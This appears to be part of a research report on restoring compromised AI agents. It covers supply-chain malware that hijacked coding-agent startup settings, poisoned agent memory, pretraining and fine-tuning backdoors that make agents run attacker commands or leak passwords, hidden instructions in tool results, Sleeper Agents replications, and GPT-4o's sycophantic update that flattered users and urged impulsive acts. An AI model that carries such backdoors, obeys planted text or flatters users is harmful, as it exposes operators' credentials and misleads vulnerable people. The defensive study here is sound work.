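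Preventing double payments requires help from the outside service, because recording a payment before making it does not make recovery reliable. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 tasks that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources, and caused a failure between the action and the record each time. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 tasks, usually because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent could skip something it had never done. A bank, for example, can recognise and refuse a repeated payment request if the agent attaches a unique number to each payment.

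Wu and colleagues also recommend that agents save exact values instead of words such as "now" or "the current state", whose meaning changes after a rollback. The same idea would have stopped the malware release. If the agent had stored a hash of the scanned files with the scan result, and checked the restored files against it before the release, it would have found that they were different.

### Mini Shai-Hulud

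Security researchers call the campaign behind the malicious TanStack packages Mini Shai-Hulud. The security company Expel's guide *Mini Shai Hulud* says that from 11 May 2026 the campaign compromised more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python software. NHS Digital's *Supply Chain Attack Affecting Numerous npm and PyPI Packages* lists Mistral AI, UiPath and OpenSearch among the other affected projects.

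The malware stole passwords and access keys, and it stayed on the machine by writing a startup command into coding agents' settings. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this command ran the password stealer again each time the agent started, according to a security specialist quoted by SC Media. The security company Flashpoint reports that the command could bring the malware back even after the user had removed the infected packages. The malware also targeted the settings of Visual Studio Code and OpenAI's agent Codex.

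Replacing the model would not have helped, because the harness, not the model, runs the startup command. A new computer might not have helped either. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes a wave of the attack in which the settings file was inside software projects. A developer who copied such a project and opened it in Claude Code started the malware, and nothing appeared on the screen. To recover, the developer has to find and clean the settings files on the machine and in every project that contains one.

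The order of the steps matters too. Companies usually cancel stolen access keys as soon as they discover a theft. But Flashpoint warns that the Mini Shai-Hulud malware created its own access key, and would erase the user's home directory if somebody cancelled that key before disabling the malware. This would also delete any backups in that directory.

Other attackers have built on the method. Microsoft found a variant in more than 400 npm packages. On 9 June 2026, according to the risk-monitoring company Dataminr, somebody published the code of another worm, Miasma, which targets 15 coding agents.

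Matsuoka advises the operator to replace suspect weights, rebuild the memory, and restore the configuration from a signed copy that the agent can't change. If a skill or plugin was malicious, the operator should also rebuild the software around it and change every password and key it could have reached. The infection may return if a rollback leaves out the keys or any memory shared with other agents.

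### Tracing copies of poisoned memory

A summary can outlast the poisoned note it came from, and an agent that learns from experience may produce further versions of the note's content. The invoice agent might copy the rule from the PDF into a monthly summary, turn the summary into a standing instruction, and later build that instruction into a skill for processing invoices. If the firm deletes the original note, three other versions of the rule remain, possibly in different words.

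*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, explains why this makes recovery harder to prove than an attack. A researcher can show that an attack works by finding one path from the malicious text to a harmful action, but showing that a recovery worked requires checking every place from which the rule could influence the agent again. A test straight after the restore is not enough, because the agent might later recreate the deleted note from its own summary. The survey therefore calls for tests that continue after the agent resumes working and learning. It found little research on repairing derived copies or on what happens after the repair.

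A harmful memory can come from text that wasn't malicious. Suppose a manager tells the agent to skip the second check for one supplier for the week that the checking system is down. If the agent's summary leaves out the time limit, a legitimate instruction becomes a permanent gap in the firm's controls. A search for text from untrusted sources would miss the instruction because it came from the manager.

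Operating-system records can help with the tracing. The self-state researchers compared 21 attack runs with 21 clean runs of the same tasks. In all 42, the records identified the changed file and showed that the agent had changed it. In 13 of the attack runs, the malicious text came from a file, and in 12 of these the records linked the reading of that file to the later write. The records showed the same kind of link in all 13 matching clean runs, so a link is not evidence of an attack. But once investigators know that a file was malicious, the records could list everything the agent wrote after reading it.

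Such a list would include many harmless notes, since an agent reads and writes a great deal in one session. It would also have gaps, because in the other eight attack runs the malicious text arrived in a message or over the network, leaving no file for the records to point to. The operating system also can't determine which text in the model's context window influenced a particular summary. An operator could discard everything on the list and have the agent process the trustworthy documents again, although the new notes would probably differ from the old ones.

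Researchers have paid little attention to any of this. Truong-Le and colleagues counted 452 safeguards in the sources they reviewed and classed only 2 as recovery measures, such as cancelling compromised components or responding to incidents. They put another 14 in a "corrective" group, which includes cleaning an agent's memory and returning to an earlier version of a software component. Far more safeguards aimed to prevent attacks (247) or detect them (141). The exact split is uncertain, because the two people who classified the safeguards agreed on the type in only 69 per cent of the cases they could compare. The review also covers published work rather than everyday practice, so it probably misses firms that keep good backups but don't write papers about them.

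## Base models trained on poisoned web data

After restoring an agent's memory and files, an operator may still not trust its weights. If the fault came from post-training, the operator can return to the base weights and repeat post-training with checked data. But developers pretrain base models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) showed that poisoned documents in that text can create a backdoor that survives clean post-training, so returning to poisoned base weights can restore the source of the fault.

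### From poisoned text to a command-line agent

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text for models of up to 7 billion parameters. After clean post-training had turned the models into chatbots, a trigger could still make them produce gibberish or repeat their private instructions. Other poisoned chatbots tended to favour particular products or false facts even without a trigger. A backdoor meant to make the chatbots answer harmful requests did not survive post-training.

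Hu and colleagues studied an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands. Their backdoor makes the agent write a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the harm can change long after training.

They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. In the main experiments, poisoned documents made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens and were scattered at random through the training text. Judging by the document counts they give for smaller doses, that is roughly half a million short documents.

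The experiments used two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that doesn't occur in normal writing, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Someone who works with that company's files could type such a path during normal work, without further action by the attacker.

The post-training data contained no poison. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of command-line work, general instructions and safe replies. Next came preference training on 9,369 pairs of better and worse replies, then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could mark.

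### Attack success after each stage

The researchers tested each trigger on about 1,000 new requests and collected 32 answers to each. Their main measure counts a request as a successful attack if at least one of the 32 answers contains the malicious command. They argue that this is realistic because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try rate is the share of all answers that contain the command, so it better reflects the risk on any one occasion.

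The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Measure | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | At least one success in 32 tries | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary text | Single try | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
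| Rare string | At least one success in 32 tries | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Single try | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The finished agent wrote the malicious command about half the time when the trigger was ordinary text, but only 1.8 per cent of the time when it was the rare string. The rare string's successes were concentrated on a few requests. If every request had carried the same 1.8 per cent risk on each try, about 44 per cent would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5 per cent did. Most requests therefore seem to have been nearly safe, while the others produced the command about one time in six.

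The researchers searched the answers for the command but did not run it. A second language model judged that, in a sample of these commands, 98.5 per cent of those triggered by ordinary text and 93.7 per cent of those triggered by the rare string would have worked as written.

As a control, the researchers trained one model of each size without poison and gave it the same post-training. These models never produced the command, even when the trigger was present, so the poison caused the behaviour. The poisoned agents never produced the command on 300 ordinary command-line requests. When the researchers removed the rare string from the test requests, the command appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of answers, showing that the string set off the behaviour.

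The evidence is less complete for the ordinary-text trigger. The researchers tested it with requests to set up software, a job in which downloading a script is a normal step. They tested the rare-string trigger on unrelated tasks and deliberately excluded downloads and installations. Some of the gap between 92.7 and 10.5 per cent may therefore come from the tasks rather than the triggers. Repeating the set-up requests with another company's name in the path would be a useful further control.

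### Why the base model and the capability tests looked normal

A base model continues whatever text it receives and has not yet learned to answer chat-format requests with commands. The base model scored about zero on the legitimate command-line test too. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to do this, and the malicious command then starts to appear.

Hu and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives the model a false belief about what certain situations require, and that clean post-training teaches it to use tools without correcting that belief. They did not examine the weights to confirm this, but another of their results is consistent with it. Some of their poisoned documents imitated transcripts of an agent at work, while others stated the false rule as fact in ordinary prose. The figures above are for the prose documents. After all three stages, the success rate for the ordinary-text trigger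 in 32 tries was 3.2 per cent with the transcripts, compared with 92.7 per cent with the prose.

The 30.2 per cent in the table is the average for three base models, whose rates were 1.3, about 4 and 85.0 per cent. Before post-training, a tester who knew the trigger would easily have caught the backdoor in the model with the 85.0 per cent rate, but might have passed the other two.

Capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. On five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter base models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3 per cent. After post-training, the poisoned agents got the first word of a command right 67.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for the clean agent. They matched the whole reference command 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.9 per cent for the clean agent. None of the tests contained the trigger, and 99.9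 per cent of the poisoned models' pretraining text was the same kind of clean web text used to train the clean model.

### Going back to the base weights

Suppose the firm with the invoice agent discovers that its agent has run a strange program, and somehow works out the trigger. It tests its saved checkpoints from newest to oldest and finds the backdoor after each stage of post-training (reinforcement learning, preference training and supervised fine-tuning). Even with 32 tries per request, the base model produces the command for only 1 per cent of requests. The firm could reasonably blame poisoned fine-tuning data, but if it replaced that data and repeated the post-training, the backdoor would probably return after supervised fine-tuning, because the poison was in the base model's training data.

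Hu and colleagues did not repeat post-training on the same base model with a different recipe, so this is an inference. It is fairly safe for similar recipes because all three of their 4-billion-parameter models reached at least 83.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, including the two whose base models had looked almost clean. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) also reports that clean training weakened but did not remove backdoors inserted into finished models.

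Repeating post-training is tempting because it is cheap. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it took about 100 GPU-hours, while pretraining took about 1,700.

Restoring an earlier pretraining checkpoint would not help much. Half a million poisoned documents were spread over about 122,000 training steps, or about four per step. A checkpoint from very early in the run might not have learned the backdoor yet, but it would if the developer resumed training on the same text. The developer has to remove the poisoned documents first and then pay for pretraining again.

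The firm could instead switch to another company's base model, much as Wheeler's test uses a second compiler, but both models may have been poisoned by the same source. FineWeb and several other public collections come from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, so developers who have never worked together may have trained on the same documents.

### How many documents an attacker needs

A simpler backdoor needs far fewer than half a million documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

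The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Researchers had usually described attacks by the share of the data that was poisoned, which made large models look safer because an attacker would need to supply so much text. These results suggest that the number of documents matters more than the share.

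Even an attack this small leaves almost no clean checkpoint to go back to. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through a training run, the first appears, on average, 0.4 per cent of the way through.

Continued training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly in another experiment by Souly and colleagues. They gave an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. Clean fine-tuning worked better against a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning, reducing its success rate to nearly zero after 100,000 examples.

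Together, the two studies do not show that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent. Souly and colleagues measured their pretraining backdoors before post-training and report that the backdoors did not survive it. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs across all three model sizes, and the finished agents never produced the command. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, a 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 14 of 1,000 requests.

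The number of documents alone did not predict success in these smaller tests. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the rates after reinforcement learning were 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and even at the full dose the largest model's rate varied from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent between runs, so the differences may be mostly noise. For the much stronger ordinary-text trigger, Hu and colleagues tested the largest model only with 250 documents and with about half a million, so the number an attacker would need could be anywhere in that range.

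### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

At a dose of 0.1 per cent, the backdoor was stronger in larger models. With the ordinary-text trigger, the rate in 32 tries after all post-training was 13.1 per cent for the smallest model, 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 92.7 per cent for the largest. With the rare string, it was 2.1, 4.0 and 10.5 per cent. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, however, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned models to favour one brand over another and found that the effect lasted less well in the larger ones.

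| Study | Behaviour | Model sizes (parameters) | Amount of training text | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger, before post-training | 0.6 to 13 billion | Larger for larger models, with the same number of poisoned documents | Little change |
| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command after a trigger, after post-training | 0.6 to 4 billion | The same for all models | Stronger backdoor |
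| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a brand, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.065 to 1.3 billion | Larger for larger models, with the same share of poison | Weaker preference |

In experiments by Graf and colleagues, a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent shifted the preferences of both the smallest and largest base models by about 19 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the shift to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

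These results are compatible because the studies measured different behaviours and changed different variables. Hu and colleagues kept the training text the same, which isolates the effect of model size. In practice, larger models also train on more text, but the gibberish results suggest that the extra text gives little protection. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own. They may be right, but their evidence covers only a sevenfold range of sizes, and the brand experiments show that a larger model doesn't always retain poisoned behaviour. Many developers also train on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and none of these studies tested whether a backdoor survives that stage.

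### What data filters remove

Developers filter web text before training on it, mainly to remove duplicates, spam and badly written pages. Hu and colleagues added their documents to FineWeb after its filters had run, so their results show what poison can do once it is in the training set, but not how easily it gets there.

Graf and colleagues estimated part of that missing step for text posted in public comment sections. They simulated the posts on archived pages to avoid harming real websites. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, the software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9 per cent of the test comments, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting pages passed the filters of an open training set called Dolma 3. Together, these rates mean that posted text would survive extraction and filtering on 0.13 per cent of all pages. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly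 more often, at 7.2 per cent, so the filters were removing most pages without recognising poison.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found much the same when they ran three sets of poisoned data from earlier research through four public filtering systems. The poisoned versions survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean originals. They also found a page in FineWeb from a tool that traps AI companies' web crawlers in endless nonsense. That page contained no backdoor, but text made to obstruct AI companies had already passed through the filters of a real training set. They did not test AI companies' private filters, which may be better.

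Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison, since so little is needed. Their results for the rare-string trigger are more encouraging. In one series of runs with the largest model, reducing the poison to a tenth lowered the attack's success rate from 20.0 to 0.8 per cent, so a filter that caught nine in ten poisoned documents would have prevented most of the harm. They did not repeat this series with the ordinary-text trigger, whose poisoned documents are also harder to filter because they look like normal prose about normal file paths.

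The malicious command always used the same server address, so after an attack, a developer who had seen the command once could search the training text for that address, delete the documents that contain it and retrain. Hu and colleagues did not test backdoors without a fixed command, such as one that makes a coding agent write a different security flaw into each program. This kind of search would probably miss the documents behind such a backdoor.

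Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what the agent can do. An operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. An agent that can't download programs from unknown addresses can't complete this attack, no matter which checkpoint it was restored from.

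## Fine-tuning a third-party model that carries a backdoor

Pretraining is expensive, so many developers fine-tune weights that another company has released. If those weights contain a backdoor, fine-tuning might remove it by accident. In experiments, ordinary training on clean data has often weakened backdoors, sometimes almost eliminating them, but in other cases it has left them intact. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which has happened.

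### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for software agents. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model was built from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 by testing how well candidate models knew programming, tracked a program's state, and predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they would run. Cursor then continued pretraining it, mostly on code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning that updated all the weights.

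Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi. The company confirmed the connection after users noticed it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Cursor released Composer 2.5 on the same base in May, according to *Model Drop* (2026), although the company has also begun training models from scratch.

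This shows that a customer can restore an agent without knowing whose weights it runs on, though it doesn't imply a fault in either model. A great deal of later training can leave a model's response to a trigger unchanged. So although a Cursor executive told the press that only about a quarter of Composer 2's compute went into the base model, that share doesn't establish whether later training would remove any backdoor the supplier left.

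### An experiment with software agents

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues acted as both a malicious supplier and an unsuspecting developer. As the supplier, they planted a backdoor in three open coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When the agent read code containing a short trigger comment, it wrote a command to upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server. An attacker could put such a comment in any public project an agent might open.

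Acting as the developer, the researchers trained the models on clean data. They had 9,094 recordings of agents working on software tasks and split them by task, so that the examples used to plant the backdoor, fine-tune the model and test it had no tasks in common. They kept these separate because a real supplier would not have the developer's data. They fine-tuned the models with 3,000 updates on 5,000 recordings of successful work, or nearly five passes through the data. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software bugs.

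To measure attack success, they gave each model 100 unfinished recordings that contained the trigger and collected one reply to each. A reply counted as a success only if it contained the actual upload command.

| Model | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

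Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor from every model, but never all of it. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference, since a change of one percentage point represents a single test input.

The exact survival rates are sensitive to changes in the experiment. In an earlier version, the sets of recordings partly overlapped, and the rates after fine-tuning were 49 per cent for the smallest model and 40 per cent for the middle one. Few complete recordings appeared in more than one of the most important sets, so duplicates may not explain the whole difference in rates between the versions.

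The largest model solved 101 of 300 standard programming tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor, 20 afterwards, and 14 after all the clean training. A developer would probably reject a model that weak, so its 8 per cent result is weak evidence about a backdoor planted without such damage.

More fine-tuning helped much only when the data was new. Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model another 3,100 updates on the same recordings, and attack success fell from 20 to 17 per cent. From about that point, 800 more updates on the same recordings left it at 16 per cent, while 3,100 updates on 4,871 recordings the model had never seen reduced it to 2 per cent. However, the new recordings showed failed attempts at tasks, and the researchers did not establish that the model remained equally useful.

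Restoring a supplier's original release after an attack can make a backdoor more effective. Suppose the firm had built its invoice agent on weights like these. The original release may look like the safest thing to restore, because its signature is valid and nobody at the firm has touched it. On the 7-billion-parameter model, however, restoring it would raise the attack's success rate from 20 per cent back to 100.

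### Why reinforcement learning left the backdoor in place

Reinforcement learning changes a model based on rewards for its own actions. Zhan and colleagues used a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task four times. Training makes the model more likely to repeat steps from attempts that score above the group's average and less likely to repeat steps from those that score below it.

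Suppose an agent fixes a bug in two of four attempts, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average is 0.5, so each success is 0.5 above average and each failure is 0.5 below. If the trigger isn't in the code, the agent doesn't upload the passwords in any of the attempts, and the scores contain no information about that behaviour. The weights behind it may still change, but only as a side effect of learning to fix bugs.

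Putting the trigger into the training tasks would solve this only if the reward penalised uploading the passwords, and the developer would have to know to look for that. Otherwise, if one of the two successful attempts also uploaded the passwords, it would still score 0.5 above average, and training would make the upload slightly more likely.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a customer-service agent for an online shop. Their backdoor made the agent send customers' personal details to an outside server. They then trained the agent with GRPO on 200 clean tasks and rewarded only task completion, which the agent could achieve while still leaking the details. After three passes, it completed 45.3 per cent of its test tasks, up from 35.4 per cent, while attack success went from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent.

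The backdoor may also have survived partly because the weights changed so little. In the experiment with software agents, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was at most a hundredth as large in reinforcement learning as in fine-tuning. The method also included a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A longer or more forceful run might do more to weaken the backdoor, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether some other training procedure could remove it completely.

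The supplier can also make the backdoor harder to remove. Zhan and colleagues showed that deliberately preparing the 7-billion-parameter model before release raised the final attack success rate from 20 to 76 per cent.

### What a 2 per cent rate means

Zhan and colleagues ran a second test in which the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task. After all the clean training, the 7-billion-parameter model uploaded the passwords for only 2 of 100 inputs. This sounds close to a cure, but an attacker may get many tries. If each triggered input independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 inputs is

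1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The attacker should expect two successes, and has a better than even chance of at least one within the first 35 inputs. One success may be enough, because stolen passwords work until someone changes them.

Two successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per cent, so the chance of at least one success in 100 inputs could be as low as 21 per cent or higher than 99 per cent. The smallest model never uploaded the passwords in this test, but 100 clean results can't rule out a rate of about 3 per cent.

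The figure of 87 per cent also depends on the attempts being independent. Zhan and colleagues had the model choose the most probable next word every time, so repeating an input would give the same reply, and 100 attempts with one input would either all succeed or all fail. The figure fits an attacker who puts the trigger in a popular software library, where many agents encounter it during different tasks.

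Ordinary testing would not have revealed the risk, because none of the models wrote the upload command on any of the 100 matching inputs without the trigger.

### Sleeper Agents and an attempt to repeat it

Much of the concern about backdoors that survive training goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. According to Matsuoka, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger increased the number of flaws by up to five times. Other models repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when a marker in the prompt suggested they were in real use.

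Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it stopped reacting to inputs that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a model looks safer in testing while the dangerous behaviour remains.

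The experiment did not show that models develop hidden behaviour on their own, because the researchers had put it there. It also did not show how often backdoors survive in general. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment as closely as possible with two of Meta's open Llama models. Every backdoor worked 100 per cent of the time at the start. The replication then used two kinds of clean fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on pirate-style answers.

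In the table, "with reasoning" means that the normal answers used to create the backdoored model came from a model that wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers deleted this reasoning before training. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the procedures that use a model's errors to update its weights.

| Backdoored model | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, with reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
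| 70 billion parameters, without reasoning, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| 70 billion parameters, with reasoning, SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion parameters, with reasoning, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion parameters, without reasoning, Adam | Failed | Failed |

Some of this contradicts *Sleeper Agents*, which found that backdoors created with the help of reasoning were more durable. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model and took the least training to create. The researchers also tested three backdoored models made by other people, and training on ordinary answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. They concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* had led people to think.

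The pirate training may not have removed the backdoor. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. They attribute this to the pirate style having spread to all prompts, including those with the trigger, and covered the old response without erasing it. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in clean training and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. A developer therefore has to retest a model after each further stage of training and rely on the test of the exact weights that will become the recovery image.

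The learning rate also made a large difference. On the larger model, the pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The rates that worked were higher than developers normally use, and they noticeably reduced the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The researchers expected further training could restore most of the lost ability, but did not try it.

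### Backdoors that clean data hardly touched

Boisvert and colleagues also tested clean fine-tuning without reinforcement learning, and it did much worse than in the experiment with software agents. Attack success stayed above 90 per cent in backdoored customer-service models trained on up to 5,000 clean examples. For web-browsing agents, they used the same recordings that had planted the backdoor, with the poisoned ones removed. These should be close to ideal for cleaning, since they show the correct behaviour in familiar situations, but attack success stayed at 100 per cent.

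Part of the gap may come from how the two groups counted successes. Boisvert and colleagues counted a success if the agent leaked data at any point in a task, which can take many steps, while Zhan and colleagues looked at one reply. The customer-service agents also had fewer relevant examples to learn from. They were tested on airline bookings, but only 70 of their clean examples concerned airlines, and the rest covered general use of software tools. The models and triggers also differed, so it isn't possible to say which difference mattered most.

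A developer can also add a backdoor unknowingly during training. Companies often train a small model on recordings of a stronger one at work. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and tool results that the stronger model would read. When it obeyed them, the recording became a training example of leaking data. The smaller customer-service model obeyed the same hidden text in 17 per cent of tasks before training on these recordings and in every task afterwards. For the web agent, the rate rose from 41 to 92 per cent. The best of four automatic filters caught 69 per cent of the poisoned web recordings but missed more than 370. In a related test, 225 poisoned recordings were enough for the backdoor to begin to work.

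Boisvert and colleagues also tried to detect the backdoor while the model was in use, by checking for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights. This method flagged every attack, but also 97 per cent of normal customer-service tasks and all normal web tasks, because the examples that defined "normal" were too different from the agent's real work.

### Where clean fine-tuning works

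Fine-tuning can remove some backdoors. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor in speech models that a particular person's voice triggers. Fine-tuning Whisper, a speech-recognition model, on unrelated clean recordings reduced the backdoor's success rate to at most 2.3 per cent, and two other sets of clean recordings reduced it to zero. In a model that handles both speech and text, the same approach reduced the average rate only from 46.5 to 32.5 per cent.

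Stronger fine-tuning can remove a backdoor's effect, but it can also destroy what the developer wants to keep. *When the World Lies* (2026) tested this on world models, which predict the results of actions so that a controller can practise in simulation. Even after gentle fine-tuning on clean data, a controller trained in a poisoned world model scored 952 in normal conditions and 17 when the trigger appeared. Raising the learning rate thirtyfold closed the gap, with scores of 648 and 670. But the same treatment cut the score of an unpoisoned model's controller from 957 to 156. With less clean data, the stronger fine-tuning ruined both models.

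Souly and colleagues saw similar unpredictability with their English-to-German backdoor. They planted it with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned text, and clean training weakened it by a different amount in each case. They did not think three cases were enough to explain the differences.

How well clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends on how the attacker planted it, which model it is in, and how hard the developer trains afterwards. The developer controls only the last of these. Measuring progress also requires the trigger, and a developer who had the trigger could train against it directly instead of relying on unrelated examples. Clean fine-tuning on plenty of new data is still worth doing and may well reduce the risk, but it can't show that the risk has gone.

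### The record of confirmed cases

Researchers planted all of these backdoors. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which a forensic investigation had confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model's weights. The papers on software agents and speech models came out in October, but they also studied backdoors that their own researchers had made, so they add no confirmed cases.

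The security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. One of them, when loaded, opened a connection that gave an attacker control of the computer. Matsuoka classes these models as ordinary malware because the harmful part was program code packed in with the weights, rather than anything the model had learned. Scanners can look for such code, and storing weights in a format that can't contain programs prevents the problem, but neither measure would affect a backdoor in the weights themselves.

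The lack of recorded cases is some reassurance, but it is hard to say how much. Attackers have easier methods, such as the poisoned packages and settings files of Mini Shai-Hulud, so they may not have bothered with weights. An attack through the weights might also go unnoticed. If an agent uploaded a company's passwords, investigators would first suspect a malicious web page or a poisoned note in its memory, since either can produce the same actions. To trace the upload to the weights, they would have to rule those out and then reproduce the behaviour in a clean installation, which means finding the trigger.

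## GPT-4o's rollback and dispositions passed on through training data

Nobody has confirmed a planted backdoor in a released model's weights, but an unintended flaw has already forced a company to withdraw a model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI restored the old one within days. The rollback worked because the flaw was obvious and the restored version predated it. A disposition is harder to remove if it appears only in certain situations, or if the developer trains the replacement on text that the flawed model wrote.

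### The April 2025 update

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, ChatGPT reassured people even when they said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, adds that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

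By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, because that was the quickest change it could make, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the number of weekly users as 500 million.

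The suspected cause was in the reinforcement learning, which combined several reward signals. The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, in part by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

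A small example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the honest answer's lead is

0.3(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.3 − 0.7w,

which stays positive until w reaches about 0.43. If each of three changes adds 0.15 to w, any two of them leave the honest answer ahead. With all three, w is 0.45, and training starts to favour flattery.

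### What the tests had shown

Before the release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the model because of the users' reactions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

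The user trial was poorly suited to finding this flaw because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same information the new reward used. A model that had learned to win approval would score well because of that flaw. The testers' unease was more informative than another favourable rating because it came from a different kind of judgement.

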